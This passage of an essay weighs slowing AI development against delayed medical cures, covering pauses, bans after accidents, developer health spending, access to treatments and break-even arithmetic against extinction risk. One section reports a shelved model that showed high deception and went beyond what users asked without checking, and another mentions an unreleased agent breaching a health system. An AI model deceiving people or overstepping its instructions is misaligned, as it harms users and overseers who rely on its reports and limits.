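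The breach could still affect medicine indirectly. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of approvals for data centres, which supply computing power for medical research as well as chatbots. Agencies that hold health data might also become more reluctant to share it with AI researchers. In 2016, England abandoned care.data, a plan to pool patients' records for research and other uses, after a public outcry over privacy, even though nobody had hacked it. But a few months is too short to detect such effects.

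Slower releases wouldn't have prevented this accident, because OpenAI had not released the agent. Stricter controls on how companies test and use models internally might have prevented it. These controls would take some researcher time but wouldn't necessarily delay a model that helps with medicine.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had been expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra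 at working without human help. That ability would be useful in a laboratory, but it also makes a deceptive model dangerous.

Researchers didn't have to wait long for a replacement after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next model, is dated 17 November, 50 days later. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks past the planned October launch, and they could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* counted 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap that would hardly have seemed slow a few years earlier.

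GPT-6.2 Astra also did better at science. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that it scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It also set a record on a test in which models interpret real biological data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have compared, so shelving it may have delayed some useful research by a few weeks, which is a very small loss for a drug that takes ten years to develop.

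This is a single favourable case, though. OpenAI had a successor nearly ready and commercial reasons to fix the problem quickly. If a company's models kept failing, its customers would have to wait much longer, unless it lowered its standards. No one knows, either, whether releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have led to a serious accident.

### What the public wants

A backlash is more likely if many people already think AI is moving too fast, and US polls suggest that most Americans would accept somewhat slower development for the sake of safety. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development, while 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and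 10% were more excited than concerned.

Medicine is a partial exception. In the same Pew survey, 66% said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. This fits the history of insulin and makes a broad ban on medical AI seem unlikely. But Americans answered these questions before the incidents of 2026, and people who favour rules in a survey don't necessarily care enough to vote on them. Pollsters also didn't ask whether people would accept slower progress on cures in return for safety.

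### How a planned pause could become permanent

Accelerationists have the opposite worry, that governments would never lift a pause they had meant to be short. In 2023, Barnett put the chance of something like this at between 10% and 50%, by which he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

He described three ways it could happen. Governments could openly ban advanced AI, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Or they could regulate so strictly that building AI remained legal but hardly anyone managed it, which he compared to nuclear power in the United States. Each extension of a pause could also make another more likely, because a longer pause would lead to a larger jump in AI when it ended, making governments more reluctant to lift it.

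Barnett's estimate covers every cause of a long ban, including public panic after an accident, so it doesn't measure how often a planned pause would turn into a long ban. His example of an extended moratorium is Germany's on nuclear power, which came straight after the Fukushima accident. It supports the case against rushing AI development at least as well as the case against pausing it.

He also sorts past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982. The US government's 2014 pause in funding for experiments that make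 viruses more dangerous also ended, but only after three years. By contrast, the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a lasting treaty, and the bans on cloning people and on editing genes that children inherit have mostly stayed in place.

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 wanted to resume it, and they knew what they had to settle first. Few people stood to gain from cloning humans, so there was little pressure to lift that ban. AI is more like recombinant DNA in this respect, because companies, governments and patients all have strong reasons to want development to resume. Barnett himself expects that countries would be tempted to break a long pause, much as some attract money by becoming tax havens, and he doesn't consider a permanent ban particularly plausible.

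Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire, including a permanent ban. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to try again when it would help. Bad rules could add paperwork and slow useful applications without making AI safer, which is probably the outcome that matters most for medicine. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and countries might cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating. An exemption for national security would shift work to the military, with less public oversight.

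Some of the dangers he lists could arise even without a pause. Campaigning for one might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race, turn some supporters to violence, or lead companies to unite against safety researchers. If people ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, they might ignore later warnings too. The remaining dangers are a recession that makes people more hostile to each other, an oppressive enforcement system, longer exposure to risks that better AI could have reduced, and a sudden leap in AI when the pause ends.

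Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this. He also accepts that calls for a pause could do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research. The list is therefore more a guide to designing a pause than a reason to reject all pauses.

Bostrom suggests two reasons why people might keep extending a pause. A government could keep putting off the launch of superintelligence, the way someone who has resolved to swim keeps putting off getting into cold water. The officials in charge might also always be people in reasonable health who would personally prefer to wait, while those who were old and sick when the pause began would have died. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but might not if one country or international body controlled the decision.

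The danger therefore depends on the type of pause. A company that pauses voluntarily can do so only while its lead lasts, which Bostrom estimates is now a few months. A government moratorium could last much longer. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere.

### Comparing the two kinds of delay

Bostrom also thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A disaster is one of the most likely causes of such a movement. If he is right, a ban passed in anger after an accident would be harder to lift than a pause that experts planned in advance, with stated conditions for ending it. An accelerationist who fears a permanent ban would then have a reason to support precautions against accidents.

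Delays after past accidents and scares have ranged from 20 months for the 737 MAX to about six years for new genetically modified crops in Europe and several decades for nuclear power in Italy. Regulators lifted the short ones once a fault had been found and fixed. Planned delays for AI, such as the wait for GPT-6.2 Astra, have so far lasted weeks, and nobody has yet tried a long one.

A simple calculation shows when a planned slowdown would save time overall. Suppose that a serious AI accident would lead to a 20-year ban. A slowdown of *d* years breaks even if it lowers the probability of that ban by *d*/20:

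| Planned slowdown | Reduction needed in the chance of a 20-year ban |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.8 percentage points |
| 1 year | 5 percentage points |
| 3 years | 15 percentage points |
| 10 years | 50 percentage points |

If the slowdown itself had a 2% chance of turning into a 20-year ban, it would need to lower the probability of a ban after an accident by about two percentage points more than each figure in the table. If the ban after an accident lasted only six years, as long as Europe went without approving new crops, a one-year slowdown would need to lower that probability by about 17 points.

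Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but a 60-day wait or a company's decision to shelve a deceptive model could plausibly prevent more delay than it causes, since such measures take little time and are unlikely to become permanent. A ten-year moratorium almost certainly couldn't, because it would have to prevent a ban that was otherwise more likely than not. A pause that long has to be justified by the lives a catastrophe would take, not by a promise of earlier cures.

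## What developers do for medicine and who would receive the cures

Some critics think AI companies promise cures mainly to avoid regulation. Even if they are right, the medical argument against slowing AI could still be sound, and readers can check its steps for themselves. Motives matter more when someone makes a forecast that nobody can check yet, such as Amodei's claim to prospective investors that AI will make cancer a relic within a decade. Readers have to rely partly on his judgement, which may be skewed because people tend to believe forecasts that would make them rich.

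It therefore makes sense to trust people more when they speak against their own interests. Dave Ricks, who thought Amodei's forecast unlikely to come true, runs Eli Lilly, which is building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory with Nvidia, according to *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026). He would benefit if AI transformed drug discovery quickly. But AI companies are also starting to compete with Eli Lilly, so he isn't neutral.

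### The charge of pretext

The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* makes the charge most directly. In it, Tristan Harris, who co-founded the centre and lost his mother to cancer in 2018, asks whether the companies are selling a false promise to justify a dangerous race, make a few people very rich and avoid regulation. He also discusses what accelerationists call the "invisible graveyard", the people who die because a cure comes late.

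The companies have something to gain. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that nearly all AI chief executives include curing cancer in their messaging. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers between digital health companies, told Bettelheim that the move into medicine was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" at a time when many Americans resent data centres. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in August that most people find the claim about curing cancer deceptive.

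But a company can have a selfish reason to promise cures and still intend to deliver them. *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (Cerullo, 2026) presents medicine as part of Anthropic's plan for growth after its share sale. If the company expects to make money from cures, it has good reason both to look for them and to exaggerate how soon they will arrive.

The charge that people cite cures to avoid regulation fits some better than others. Amodei moved from biology to AI partly to find treatments faster, and he has called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, which someone trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. The charge is more plausible when someone cites cures to oppose a rule that wouldn't delay any drug, such as a requirement to publish safety plans.

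### What the developers spend

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest commitment. It promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, which means preparing society for the problems AI may cause. That is about a fifth of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which its chair, Bret Taylor, put at about $130 billion at the time, according to DHInsights.

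In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year. At that rate the $25 billion would last 25 years, although OpenAI describes this as an early stage and expects the work to grow quickly. Medicine will get only part of the $1 billion, which also has to cover jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

The OpenAI Foundation's medical funding will go to Alzheimer's research, public health datasets and diseases that kill many people, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The datasets could be especially valuable because private companies invest so little in public data.

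Google's main medical venture is Isomorphic Labs. Bettelheim reports that it recently raised $2.1 billion to hire more AI and clinical staff, and that it does research with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson. The money came from investors hoping for a return, and Isomorphic may take years to spend it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, groups Isomorphic with its other small ventures in its accounts, so the accounts don't show how Isomorphic's spending compares with Google's spending on general AI. The big drug companies together spend $150 to $200 billion a year on research and development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The $2.1 billion Isomorphic raised is just over 1% of that.

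Anthropic's founders described the company's medical work in the letter to investors that accompanied the share sale. Constantin reports that the company helps drug makers with tasks from discovery to clinical trials, and that the letter cites cutting the time needed to write trial reports "from months to minutes". That could bring a drug to patients a few months sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the trial itself, because researchers write the report after treating and following up the patients.

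Anthropic has also started looking for drugs itself. The Decoder reports that the company's programmes focus on diseases that large drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic has not published a budget for these programmes. The Decoder also reports that John Jumper, who helped develop AlphaFold, has joined the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was paying more than $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a startup about eight months old that makes AI for biology.

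Anthropic's *Gates Foundation partnership* commits $200 million over four years in grants, technical support and credits for using Claude. The largest part is for health in poorer countries, but the commitment also covers education and economic mobility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $200 million in a little over a day. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

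These comparisons don't prove that the medical promises are insincere. A developer would spend nearly everything on chips whether it believed that powerful general AI was the fastest way to cure cancer or only wanted to sell coding tools. Spending on public datasets and unprofitable diseases is better evidence of sincerity, because it is harder to explain by profit alone. The amounts are still small for companies that expect to end most disease.

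Anthropic's legal structure would let its directors spend heavily on medicine but doesn't require them to. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

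### Deaths that existing treatments could prevent

Amodei thinks actually curing cancer would win the public's trust. According to Constantin, an OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly deliver medical advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to judge AI companies by prices and access as well as results. Access also affects how many lives a faster discovery would save.

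In 2018 Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* how many people die because they don't get good treatment that already exists. They compared death rates from 61 conditions in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. The difference came to 15.6 million deaths in 2016. They then excluded deaths that public health measures, such as preventing illness, could have avoided. That left 8.6 million deaths that better healthcare could have prevented, or about 15% of all deaths worldwide that year.

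About 3.6 million of these people didn't get care, and the other 5 million got poor care. The estimate is rough, since patients in poor countries may be sicker for reasons that better hospitals couldn't fix. It also leaves out preventable deaths in rich countries. But even half of 8.6 million would be a very large number of deaths that could be prevented without any new discovery.

Anthropic notes, for example, that human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, leads to about 350,000 deaths a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Regulators approved the first HPV vaccine in 2006. Anthropic plans to use Claude to look for new HPV therapies, which could help women who already have the virus and so benefit little from the vaccine. But many of those women live where the health system has not managed to deliver the vaccine, and a new therapy would have to reach them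 through the same system.

### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C shows how long a real cure can take to reach people. The virus often damages the liver for decades before the patient notices. In December 2013 the FDA approved sofosbuvir, a pill that, combined with other new drugs, cures more than 95% of patients in about 12 weeks.

Gilead, the company that sells sofosbuvir, charged $84,000 for a course in the United States. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that manufacturers could produce a course for $68 to $136. That year Gilead agreed to let Indian companies sell cheap copies in 91 poorer countries, but the agreement left out several large middle-income countries, including Brazil and China. The price of a course eventually fell to about $60 in some places.

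Yet the World Health Organization estimated in its 2024 hepatitis report that only 20% of people with chronic hepatitis C had been treated by the end of 2022, nine years after the approval, and that only 36% knew they had it. About 240,000 people died of the disease that year. Even in the United States, only about a third of people diagnosed in the decade to 2022 had cleared the virus, partly because some insurers refused to pay until a patient's liver was badly damaged.

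Egypt did much better. It had one of the highest infection rates in the world, and in 2014 it negotiated a price of $900 a course. Local companies later made the drugs for much less. From October 2018 the government tested about 50 million people in seven months and offered free treatment to those infected. By 2023, according to the World Health Organization, Egypt had diagnosed 87% of people with hepatitis C and treated 93% of those it had diagnosed. A poorer country can therefore deliver a cure within a decade if it gets a low price and its government makes the effort.

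### How slow access changes the cost of a delay

Slow access to a cure means that fewer lives depend on when it is discovered, but only if something other than the discovery determines when people get it.

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, 200,000 in rich countries and 800,000 in poor ones. Patients in rich countries get a perfect cure as soon as regulators approve it. The table shows what happens if slower AI development delays approval from 2036 to 2037.

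| When poor countries get the cure | Approved in 2036 | Approved in 2037 | Extra deaths from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years after approval | 2046 | 2047 | 1,000,000 |
| When enough clinics are ready | 2046 | 2046 | 200,000 |
| Never | Never | Never | 200,000 |

In the first row, poor countries get the cure ten years after approval, so delaying approval by a year also delays their access by a year. The slowdown causes as many deaths as it would if everyone got the cure immediately, but most of them happen a decade later. In the second row, poor countries could not have used the cure before 2046 anyway, so slowing AI harms only patients in rich countries.

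Hepatitis C was a mixture of the two. Manufacturers could make cheap copies only after the drug existed, so discovering it earlier would probably have brought prices down earlier, but that wouldn't by itself have trained health workers or paid for tests. For diseases where money and clinics are the main obstacle, an estimate based on everyone getting a cure at once will greatly exaggerate the deaths caused by a short delay.

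Slow access to cures matters more in an estimate that counts only people alive today, because many patients in poor countries who are already seriously ill would die before a new cure reached them, whether or not anyone slowed AI.

### Whether AI could make treatment cheaper

Supporters of faster AI can reply that access need not stay this slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. That would be much faster than hepatitis C treatment spread worldwide, but slower than it spread in Egypt. He expects this to take great effort from governments, charities and AI companies.

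AI might help by making drugs cheaper to develop. OpenAI cites Eroom's law, the finding by Jack Scannell and colleagues that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Foundation* reports that the Foundation believes AI can lower these costs. Companies might then develop drugs for diseases whose patients can't pay much.

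Lower research costs wouldn't solve every commercial problem, though. Marcus quotes Javorsky's point that new antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and went bankrupt less than a year later. Lower research costs would have reduced its debts without increasing its sales.

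Companies also don't set prices mainly by what a drug costs to make, as sofosbuvir shows. Competition does more to lower prices. In 2017 a rival company, AbbVie, launched a hepatitis C treatment at $26,400, less than a third of sofosbuvir's original price. If AI helped several companies find equally good drugs for the same disease, patients might benefit from lower prices even if none of the drugs was a breakthrough.

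AI could also improve the care people receive, which matters because poor care accounted for more of the deaths in Kruk's estimate than lack of care. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI system that warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, although the study didn't show that their patients recovered better.

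AI doesn't always make care cheaper. Bettelheim notes that it has raised some American health costs because note-taking software documents more of the care that doctors deliver. In Nairobi, the larger obstacle may be paying for the drugs and tests that the AI recommends.

The Nairobi system used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so clinics could keep using the system if a slowdown left existing models available. Stronger models might give better advice, but most of the 8.6 million deaths in Kruk's estimate were from conditions that doctors elsewhere already knew how to treat.

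## How many lives a year of delay would cost

Estimates of the lives lost to slower AI run from almost none to a billion, mostly because people make different assumptions and rarely state them. A simple formula shows what the assumptions are. For each year of slowdown, the number of lives lost is

*L* = *D* × *p* × *k*

Here *D* is the number of people who die each year, *p* is the share of those deaths that the delayed cures would prevent once patients were using them, and *k* is the number of years patients' access is delayed for each year that AI development is delayed.

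A one-year delay to a cure causes one year's worth of preventable deaths, even if the cure would go on saving people for centuries. Suppose patients get a cure in 2037 instead of 2036. Someone who falls ill in 2040 gets it either way, so the only lives lost to the delay are those of people who die of the disease in 2036. The total is the same if the cure spreads gradually. Suppose it would have reached a quarter of patients in its first year, half in its second, three-quarters in its third and everyone in its fourth. A one-year delay then leaves an extra quarter of patients untreated in each of those four years, which adds up to one full year of deaths.

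### Where the three numbers come from

Annual deaths are the easiest to estimate. The UN estimates about 62 million for 2024, and the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project, counted 60.1 million in 2023, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. But the toll of a delay depends on how many people die in the years when patients would otherwise have had the cure, and that number is rising. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025) estimates that cancer killed 10.4 million people in 2023 and forecasts 18.6 million deaths in 2050. Delaying a cancer cure by a year would therefore lead to nearly 80% more deaths if the delay fell in 2050 than if it fell in 2023.

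The preventable share of deaths is much harder to estimate. At the high end, a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, calls nearly all deaths "in some sense, preventable" with advanced enough technology, although its author wants AI to move a lot more slowly. If AI led to cures for every chronic disease but did nothing about infections or injuries, the share would be 74%, based on the World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*. That would be about 46 million deaths a year.

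A cure for cancer would prevent at most about a sixth of all deaths, and only if everyone got it. Nearly two-thirds of cancer deaths happen outside high-income countries, so a cure that reached only those countries would prevent at most 3.6 million deaths a year. About 42% of cancer deaths are linked to risks that people or governments can reduce, such as smoking, so prevention would also leave fewer deaths for a cure to prevent.

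Even the causes of death are uncertain. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023 were recorded with meaningful information about the cause. Researchers have to estimate the causes of the rest with statistical models.

The value of *k*, the number of years a cure is delayed for each year AI is delayed, depends on what is holding up the cure. It is 1 if nobody can start work on the cure until the AI arrives. It is 0.5 if AI would make discovery twice as fast and researchers keep working without it in the meantime. It is close to 0 if clinical trials are already full, or if specialised AI or existing models would find the cure anyway. It could be negative if a slowdown prevented an accident that would have led to a longer ban.

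If patients in poor countries would never get a cure, that lowers *p*. Lowering *k* as well would count the same obstacle twice.

### Three illustrations

The cases in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Annual deaths | Share the cures prevent | Years of delay per year of slowdown | Lives lost per year of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every death is preventable | 62 million | 100% | 1 | 62 million |
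| AI helps to cure half of cancers | 10 million | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 million |
| Trial capacity is the limit | Any | Any | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The top row requires treatments for ageing, infections and injuries as well as cancer, and everyone in the world would have to get them.

The cancer case comes to nearly 7,000 deaths a day. If a 60-day wait for a new AI model delayed all of AI's medical uses by 60 days, it would lead to about 410,000 deaths in the cancer case and 10 million if every death were preventable. The total is large even though most patients would live through a wait that short, because so many people are ill at any time.

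The last case applies only to drugs that would have had to queue for trials anyway.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, uncertainty about each one compounds. If the preventable share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and *k* anywhere from 0.1 to 1, a year's slowdown would lead to between 0.6 million and 50 million deaths. Anyone who quotes a single death toll should therefore say which values they used.

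### Checking Barnett's billion

Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay to medicine itself would cause a billion early deaths among people alive today, so his figure doesn't depend on *k*. At present rates, about 620 million people die in ten years. Even if the delayed discoveries would have prevented all those deaths, his figure is about 60% too high.

Barnett's figure of a billion deaths from a ten-year delay would be right if annual deaths averaged 100 million during the delay. UN projections suggest that deaths will reach that level in roughly the 2060s. Most of the people dying then would be people alive today, because UN DESA, which makes the projections, expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or older by the late 2050s. So the figure fits a scenario in which treatments for ageing would have arrived around the 2060s and a slowdown delayed them by ten years. Amodei and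 Hassabis expect AI to defeat most diseases decades earlier than that. If the treatments would have arrived in the mid-2030s, when fewer people will be dying each year, they would have to be delayed by about 13 years to result in a billion deaths.

Another way to reach a billion is to include people who live to get the treatment but get it late. Suppose a drug halves the rate of ageing. Someone who starts taking it at 50 has the body of a typical 80-year-old at 110, while someone who starts at 60 reaches that point at 100. A ten-year delay would shorten the lives of nearly all middle-aged and older people who lived to get the drug by about ten years, so a billion might be too low. Barnett says only that a delay could "contribute to" the deaths, which is loose enough to include these people.

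The number is much lower, however, if AI never produces a treatment for ageing. At present rates, delaying a cure for half of cancers by ten years would lead to about 50 million deaths, a twentieth of Barnett's figure.

### Curing one disease or slowing ageing

Eliminating a single disease adds little to the average life, because the people it would have killed soon face other fatal diseases. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, removed cancer deaths from Germans' chance of dying at each age and recalculated their life expectancy. It rose by 3.25 years at birth, and by an average of 2.66 years for Germans already alive. He cites similar results from other countries, with gains at birth of 3.6 years for Dutch girls and 4.1 for Dutch boys, and two to three years in the United States.

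The gain is small because the risk of death rises so steeply with age. The economic model that Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, fitted to American data implies that the risk doubles about every seven years. A 60-year-old has roughly a 0.9% chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old about 6%. Preventing a quarter of deaths at every age would give an 80-year-old the risk that a 77-year-old has now, so it would add about three years of life. The same formula gives the gains from preventing more:

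| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 75% | 14 |
| 90% | 24 |

Curing several diseases together therefore adds more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each one alone. Preventing three-quarters of deaths adds 14 years, rather than the nine that three separate gains of three years would total. But even preventing 90% would add only 24 years, because the remaining risk would keep doubling as people age. A treatment that slowed this doubling could add far more years, and would also keep people healthy for longer.

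Scott and colleagues estimated how much Americans would be willing to pay for such a treatment. Slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. Government agencies use this kind of calculation to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. About $75 trillion of the $367 trillion is the value to people not yet born, so someone who takes the person-affecting view would count only $292 trillion.

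At 2% interest, $367 trillion is equivalent to about $7.2 trillion a year, or a third of American GDP in 2019. That is roughly what the country would lose if a slowdown delayed such a treatment by a year, assuming the treatment works and everyone can get it immediately.

These estimates depend heavily on the method. In an earlier model, a gain of 2.2 years was worth $7.1 trillion, whereas Scott and colleagues valued a gain of two years at $75 trillion. When they counted only people over 50 and used assumptions closer to the earlier model's, their figure fell to $21 trillion. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* notes that the estimates differ widely, but that in both models slowing ageing is worth far more than curing a major disease.

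Some progress against ageing might not need better AI. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, may protect against several diseases of old age. Scott and colleagues used a study of 41,204 older men with diabetes to estimate that starting the drug at 75 would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.9 years, nearly as much as Gandjour calculated for eliminating cancer. The effect may be much smaller in people without diabetes, and no large trial has yet confirmed it. A slowdown in AI wouldn't stop anyone from running such a trial or, if the effect is real, from taking the drug.

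### Deaths and life-years

Counting deaths gives the same weight to a person who would have lived another six months as to one who would have lived another 60 years. A count of life-years reflects that difference, but it depends on how long people would live after being cured.

*The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that cancer caused the loss of 263 million life-years in 2023, or about 25 per death. It compares each person's age at death with a standard life expectancy for that age, which is a generous measure of what a cure would add. Gandjour instead assumes that people who survive cancer die of other causes at the usual rates. Cancer causes about a quarter of German deaths, so his average gain of 3.25 years per person is about 13 years for each person who would have died of cancer. Germans also tend to get cancer later in life than people in poorer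 countries, which explains some of the difference.

With these two figures, the 2.5 million deaths in the cancer illustration amount to 33 to 63 million lost life-years. If every death were preventable, and each of the 62 million people lived another 40 years, the loss would be about 2.5 billion life-years. That is 40 to 75 times the loss in the cancer case, compared with 25 times when measured in deaths, so counting deaths understates how much the possibility of treating ageing matters.

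The health of those extra years matters too. In Scott and colleagues' model, a 60-year-old would pay about $258,000 for an extra year of life expectancy if health declined at the usual rate, but $379,000 if ageing slowed. Adjusting life-years for quality therefore makes delaying treatments for ageing look worse compared with delaying drugs that only keep frail people alive.

Counting life-years also gives more weight to children's deaths. According to The Tribune, about 4.7 million children under five died in 2023, less than half the number of people who died of cancer. But if each child had lived to 73, the world's average life expectancy, they would have lived about 340 million more years in total, more than were lost to cancer. UN DESA describes deaths at this age as largely preventable already. Most of these children needed vaccines, clean water or ordinary medical care, and slowing frontier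 AI would do little to delay these.

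## Weighing delayed cures against the risk of catastrophe

If AI would prevent every death, a slowdown that postponed its benefits by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.76 percentage points would save the same number of living people on average, so the slowdown would save living people on balance if it lowered that probability by more than that.

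This is the earlier comparison, *r* × *N* > *L*, with nearly the largest value *L* could have today. Smaller medical gains and shorter delays need much less from safety:

| Delay | Deaths it leads to | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year, if every death is preventable | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| One year, if AI helps to cure half of cancers | 2.5 million | 0.03 points |
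| 60 days, if every death is preventable | 10 million | 0.12 points |
| 60 days, if AI helps to cure half of cancers | 410,000 | 0.005 points |
| Barnett's ten-year setback to medicine | 1 billion | 12 points |

The break-even is a little lower if some risk remains after the delay, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a remaining risk of 20%, four in five of the 62 million would have lived to benefit from the cures, and the break-even for a one-year delay falls to about 0.6 percentage points.

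Whether a slowdown can achieve this depends on the starting risk. If every death is preventable, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5% can't justify a year's delay this way, even if the delay would remove the risk completely. At a starting risk of 20%, the delay would need to remove only about a twenty-sixth of the risk.

### Barnett's and Greenblatt's figures

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has argued with Barnett about how much a year's delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Greenblatt would accept the delay if it lowered existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Existential risk is broader than extinction and includes permanently losing control to AI. Much of the 0.1 points allows for outside dangers, such as a nuclear war during the delay that left AI in less careful hands. If deaths during the wait were the only downside, he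 would accept a year's delay for a reduction of just 0.002 points. That is nearly 400 times lower than the break-even because he gives great weight to the long-term future.

He guesses that most people's values also imply a figure of around 0.1 points, since they care more about their children growing up than about old people living longer. Barnett thinks it is closer to 1 point, noting how much people spend on healthcare and how little on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that people also spend very little on fighting ageing. Barnett answered that a lot of ordinary medical research helps older people, even if scientists don't call it ageing research, and Greenblatt partly conceded the point. Spending is a weak guide to people's values here, because they may neglect extinction only because they think it unlikely or beyond their control.

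Greenblatt and Barnett disagree more about facts than about values. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could roughly halve the risk. If the risk started at 20%, it would fall by 10 percentage points, more than the 3.8 points needed to offset the deaths from a five-year delay. Barnett doubts that even a long and well-timed pause would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. If he is right, the deaths from a pause would outweigh the reduction in risk for anyone who counts only the living and expects AI to prevent most deaths.

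### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In February 2026 Bostrom published the most detailed attempt so far to weigh delayed cures against the risk of catastrophe for people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation, and rejects the common analogy between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation is much more dangerous on the day, but if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

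The surgery analogy fits an 85-year-old patient, who has little time left. It fits a healthy ten-year-old less well, because the child doesn't need the operation soon and would have to undergo it with everyone else, whether or not they agreed to it.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

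Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the thresholds would be 99% and 67%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which an average person would gain nothing from the launch if the only alternative were never to launch, so it can't be used to choose between launching this year and launching in five years. Most people would also refuse a gamble long before its average payoff fell to zero. Greenblatt guesses that someone with ordinary values who cared only about people alive today would put off superintelligence indefinitely if they expected it to kill between 5% and 20% of people, even if waiting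 did nothing to reduce the danger.

The threshold also depends on everyone getting the treatments. If only one person in a hundred got them and the rest still lived another 40 years, people would live about 54 more years on average after a success, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 25%.

### How long to wait

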